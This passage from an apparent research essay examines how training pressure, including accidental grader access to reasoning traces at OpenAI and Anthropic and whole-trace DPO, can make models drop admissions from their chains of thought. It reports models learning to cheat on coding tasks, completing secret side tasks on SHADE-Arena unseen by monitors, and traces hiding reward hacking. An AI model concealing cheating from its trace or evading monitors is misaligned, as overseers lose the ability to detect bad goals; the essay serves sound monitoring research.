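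Much of the disagreement is about what the score can penalise. Penalising incriminating statements rewards a model for leaving them out of its trace. Scoring readability doesn't do this in principle, but in practice a judge may mark down incriminating statements anyway. A judge like the one in *Decomposing the Delta* could penalise "maybe I should just skip the tests" as a digression, even though nobody had told it to penalise cheating.

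### Pressure by direct and indirect routes

Direct pressure means that developers compute a score from the trace. Korbak and colleagues include scores for shorter traces, valid steps, a particular style or the absence of offensive content. By this definition, much of the training that shortens traces applies direct pressure, even though it is meant only to save computation.

Training a model's answers to score well with a reward model can also change its reasoning traces, even if no scorer reads the traces, because the same parameters usually produce both. Researchers call this spillover.

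Human raters' preferences about traces can also shape the model's traces, even when the reward model scores only the answers. Suppose raters see two answers with their traces and dislike traces in which the model doubts the user's honesty. They then tend to reject the cautious answers that follow such doubts. A reward model trained on these choices, but given only the answers, learns to give cautious answers low scores. Reinforcement learning with that reward model makes cautious answers rarer, along with the doubts that led to them.

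Over several training runs, monitoring can itself favor cheats that don't show up in traces. When developers read traces, find a cheat and repair the flaw that allowed it, they remove the cheats that models openly describe, while those that leave no sign in the trace survive into the next run. Publishing traces might help outsiders find problems, but Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about it because they expect it to bring legal and reputational pressure to make traces look safe.

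### Graders that saw traces by accident

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* restates a commitment not to apply direct pressure to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it still refrained from training on traces. Both companies nevertheless applied direct training pressure to traces by mistake.

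Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the OpenAI case. In some of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, the models that graded attempts could read the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found the error by building a system to detect such exposure and running it on past training. Redwood had earlier praised the company for apparently avoiding this problem, which shows how hard it is to detect from outside.

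In an April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a technical fault had given the code that computes rewards access to traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases preference models received the traces too. The fault affected computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic wrote that the same fault had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but it gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview. Redwood's review applies the figure to all three models.

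Later estimates differ. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi quotes figures from Anthropic's August 2026 report of 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and 2.7% for the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He describes them as lower bounds. Anthropic had more than once believed it had removed nearly all the leaks, then found others.

Redwood Research argues that a few hours of checking should have caught the largest leak. If a fault affects 8% of episodes, a random sample of 100 reward inputs will miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. An earlier fault in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, and the same check would miss it at least 99% of the time. Redwood also suggests changing only the trace in a sample of episodes and checking whether the reward changes, a test that a program can run at scale.

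### Did monitoring get worse?

For OpenAI's models, the evidence is mostly reassuring. Giving the graders access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the rewards they assigned, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same score, but did not repeat the much larger training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded traces and looked for changes in their properties. All but one of these experiments used more graded samples than the training of any released model did.

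Redwood Research's reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the error. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the graded attempts, and the grader marks down only those. The grader saw 1.5% of all attempts, so the penalty would fall on 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives 150 in a million, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The model could have stopped mentioning its goals by the end of training without any change in its score on ordinary monitorability tests. The reviewer put the chance that the error suppressed signs of this kind at roughly 3%.

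The comparison of graders also has limited precision. Two graders that cannot see traces might disagree on 3% of attempts just because their prompts differ slightly, so an effect of the trace on 1% of scores could go unnoticed. The reviewer guesses that the whole run may have used ten trillion tokens. One percent of 1.5% of that is 1.5 billion tokens, which could be more than the total used for training in most published experiments on how quickly reinforcement learning damages traces.

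OpenAI's deliberate grading experiments partly address this worry, because they show that some properties, such as how confident a trace sounds, change slowly. But rare admissions may disappear faster than tone changes. Without them, a monitor could probably still detect the model planning harmful actions. The greater loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals.

Anthropic's evidence is less comforting. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time with long traces, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Other results were more reassuring. Replacing the model's traces with paraphrases didn't hurt its mathematics, so it wasn't using wording as a hidden code there, and it couldn't keep a password secret through long conversations. In April, Anthropic did not know whether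 the exposure had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August, according to Zvi's summary, the company believed that the exposure had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor, though it saw no sign that traces had become less faithful.

The fault may not have caused the rise on SHADE-Arena, because Mythos Preview was also more capable than the models before it, and OpenAI found that larger models were somewhat better at controlling what they write in their traces. Comparing Mythos Preview with a copy trained without the fault would separate the two explanations.

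In an appendix to Redwood's post on the Anthropic cases, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that spillover puts more pressure on traces than accidental grading does, because Anthropic's models sometimes do their thinking in the answer, which training does score. New models can also learn old habits by imitation, because Anthropic starts their training on transcripts from earlier models, going back to ones that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces. A developer could therefore stop all grading of traces today and still train a model on the results of past grading.

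### What a comparison of whole traces rewards

Redwood's check, in which a program changes only the trace and looks for a change in the reward, would find one on almost every DPO pair, because the implicit reward adds up a term for every token in both traces. Whole-trace DPO therefore scores the trace as part of its normal operation, which would count as an accident in reinforcement learning.

However, reinforcement learning on answers also changes the probability of every token in a trace. What matters for monitoring is whether the training favours one wording over another when both lead to the same answer. The formula for the ideal model in the derivation of DPO settles this for a simple case. If the reward depends only on the answer, so that $R(x,r,y)=R(x,y)$, the reward cancels once the answer is fixed:

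$$\pi^*(r\mid x,y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r,y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{r'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(r',y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x,y).$$

The ideal model differs from the reference model only in how often it gives each answer. For any given answer, it writes the same mix of traces. DPO can approach this if one model writes both responses and a checker labels them by their answers. With a limited number of pairs, training still picks up accidental differences in wording, as Zhu and colleagues' measurements of trace noise suggest.

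Pairs from a strong and a weak model work differently. Write $q_w$ for the probability that the stronger model writes a response and $q_l$ for the probability that the weaker one does. Given two responses, one from each model, the chance that the first is the chosen one follows from Bayes' rule, and it has exactly the Bradley-Terry form with

$$R(x,r,y)=\log\frac{q_w(r\mid x)}{q_l(r\mid x)}+\log\frac{q_w(y\mid x,r)}{q_l(y\mid x,r)}+\text{constant}.$$

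The first term scores the trace alone. It is high for any feature that is more likely to appear in the stronger model's traces, whether that is a valid deduction, a comma after "Wait" or the lack of any mention of a hint.

Suppose both models follow planted hints equally often, but the weaker one admits it in 20% of its traces and the stronger one in 10%, and they otherwise write alike. The odds of an admission are 1 to 4 and 1 to 9, so an admission changes the reward by $\log(4/9)$, or −0.81. At the optimum of the loss, DPO multiplies the trained model's odds of admitting a hint by $(4/9)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a model that began at 20% would end at 10%. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 1/3,300, and admissions would almost vanish. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves in the same direction. The experiment in which a preference for three headings over two produced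 81 headings showed similar extrapolation. If the stronger model admitted hints more often than the weaker one, DPO would make admissions more common instead.

### From reinforcement learning to fixed pairs

OpenAI's 2025 finding applies only weakly to a single round of training on fixed pairs. In reinforcement learning, a model keeps trying new wordings, and the score reinforces any that happen to hide a plan from the scorer, so concealment can grow from a few lucky attempts. DPO on fixed pairs can amplify only what those pairs already contain. This limit no longer holds if developers sample new pairs after each round.

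Labels for quality also don't penalise a confession of cheating as such, and pairs of mathematics solutions rarely contain one. Training on them would teach concealment only if concealment correlated with quality. Such a correlation can teach a model unintended behaviour, as happened with the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced in Olmo 3 Instruct.

Filters can also introduce bias. If a developer removes chosen responses that contain worrying text but leaves the rejected ones unfiltered, any such text that remains is in the rejected responses, and DPO makes it less likely. Ettinger and colleagues' filter was one-sided in this way, though it did not screen for bad intentions. Anthropic reports a related exception to its own rule: it selected some of its supervised fine-tuning data using filters that had access to traces. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered data only fails to teach the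 missing text, whereas DPO with a one-sided filter trains the model against it.

The amount of scored text is also substantial. If the 200,000 pairs for Olmo 3 Think averaged 10,000 tokens per trace, the labels applied to about four billion tokens of reasoning. Redwood estimated 1.5 billion for GPT-5.4 Thinking and considered that too large to dismiss. The figures aren't equivalent, because each DPO label is spread over many differences at once, and an admission might be one of the rarest. But Hong and colleagues halved the length of traces with only 400 pairs, so a model doesn't need much data to learn a consistent difference.

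The penalty for leaving the reference model might protect traces by discouraging strange wording, but it might also make them misleading. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks where they could cheat, after asking them not to. Both learned to cheat, but only the model trained without a KL penalty produced traces that matched its actions. Perhaps the penalty kept the other model's traces close to the reference model's innocent wording while the reward changed its actions. DPO's loss includes a similar restraint through $\beta$. The comparison rests on two runs, and most preference pairs offer no chance to cheat, so the result justifies little more than testing for the effect.

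On present evidence, whole-trace DPO on quality labels seems unlikely to teach a model to hide a scheme. More plausibly, the model would gradually stop making small admissions, such as where a hint came from or which step was a guess. This effect depends on a difference between the preferred and rejected traces that developers can measure before training.

### A test with the Olmo 3 checkpoints

Olmo 3 Think suits such a test because Kou and colleagues have already sampled its checkpoints from before and after DPO, and the two models that wrote its pairs are also open. Researchers would first give those two models, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, questions with planted hints and record how often each follows a hint and how often its trace mentions doing so. The reward formula predicts that DPO makes Olmo 3 mention this less often if the larger model mentions it less often than the smaller one,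 and more often if the reverse is true.

Researchers would then run OpenAI's intervention tests on the last SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint, with identical prompts and sampling settings. DPO raised the model's accuracy, so the DPO checkpoint may follow wrong hints less often. The comparison should therefore cover only questions where the hint changes both checkpoints' answers, and researchers should use a separate batch of responses to pick those questions.

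Training two more copies of the model would show what caused any change. One would imitate only the chosen traces, with no comparison to the rejected ones, as in Ettinger and colleagues' experiment. The other would train on the same pairs with the labels reversed. If openness falls under the normal labels and rises under the reversed ones, the contrast between the two models' traces caused the change. If it falls in all three copies, the more likely cause is further training on these texts.

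A second measurement would test whether DPO makes traces easier for the model to control. OpenAI's CoT-Control suite contains more than 13,000 tasks with an instruction about the model's trace, such as avoiding a certain word. Frontier models obeyed between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. In a version of Olmo 3 that went straight to reinforcement learning on mathematics, the rate fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) later found that reinforcement learning and data written by models can both increase this control, so reinforcement learning doesn't always lower the rate. Other models wrote all the responses in Olmo 3's preference pairs, so a rise after DPO is quite possible.

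Smaller samples can reveal only larger changes. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of hint-driven answers before DPO and 75% after. Researchers would need about 1,100 hint-driven answers from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible for a 7-billion-parameter model. If an admission appears in 0.1% of traces and DPO halves the rate, they would need about 47,000 traces from each checkpoint.
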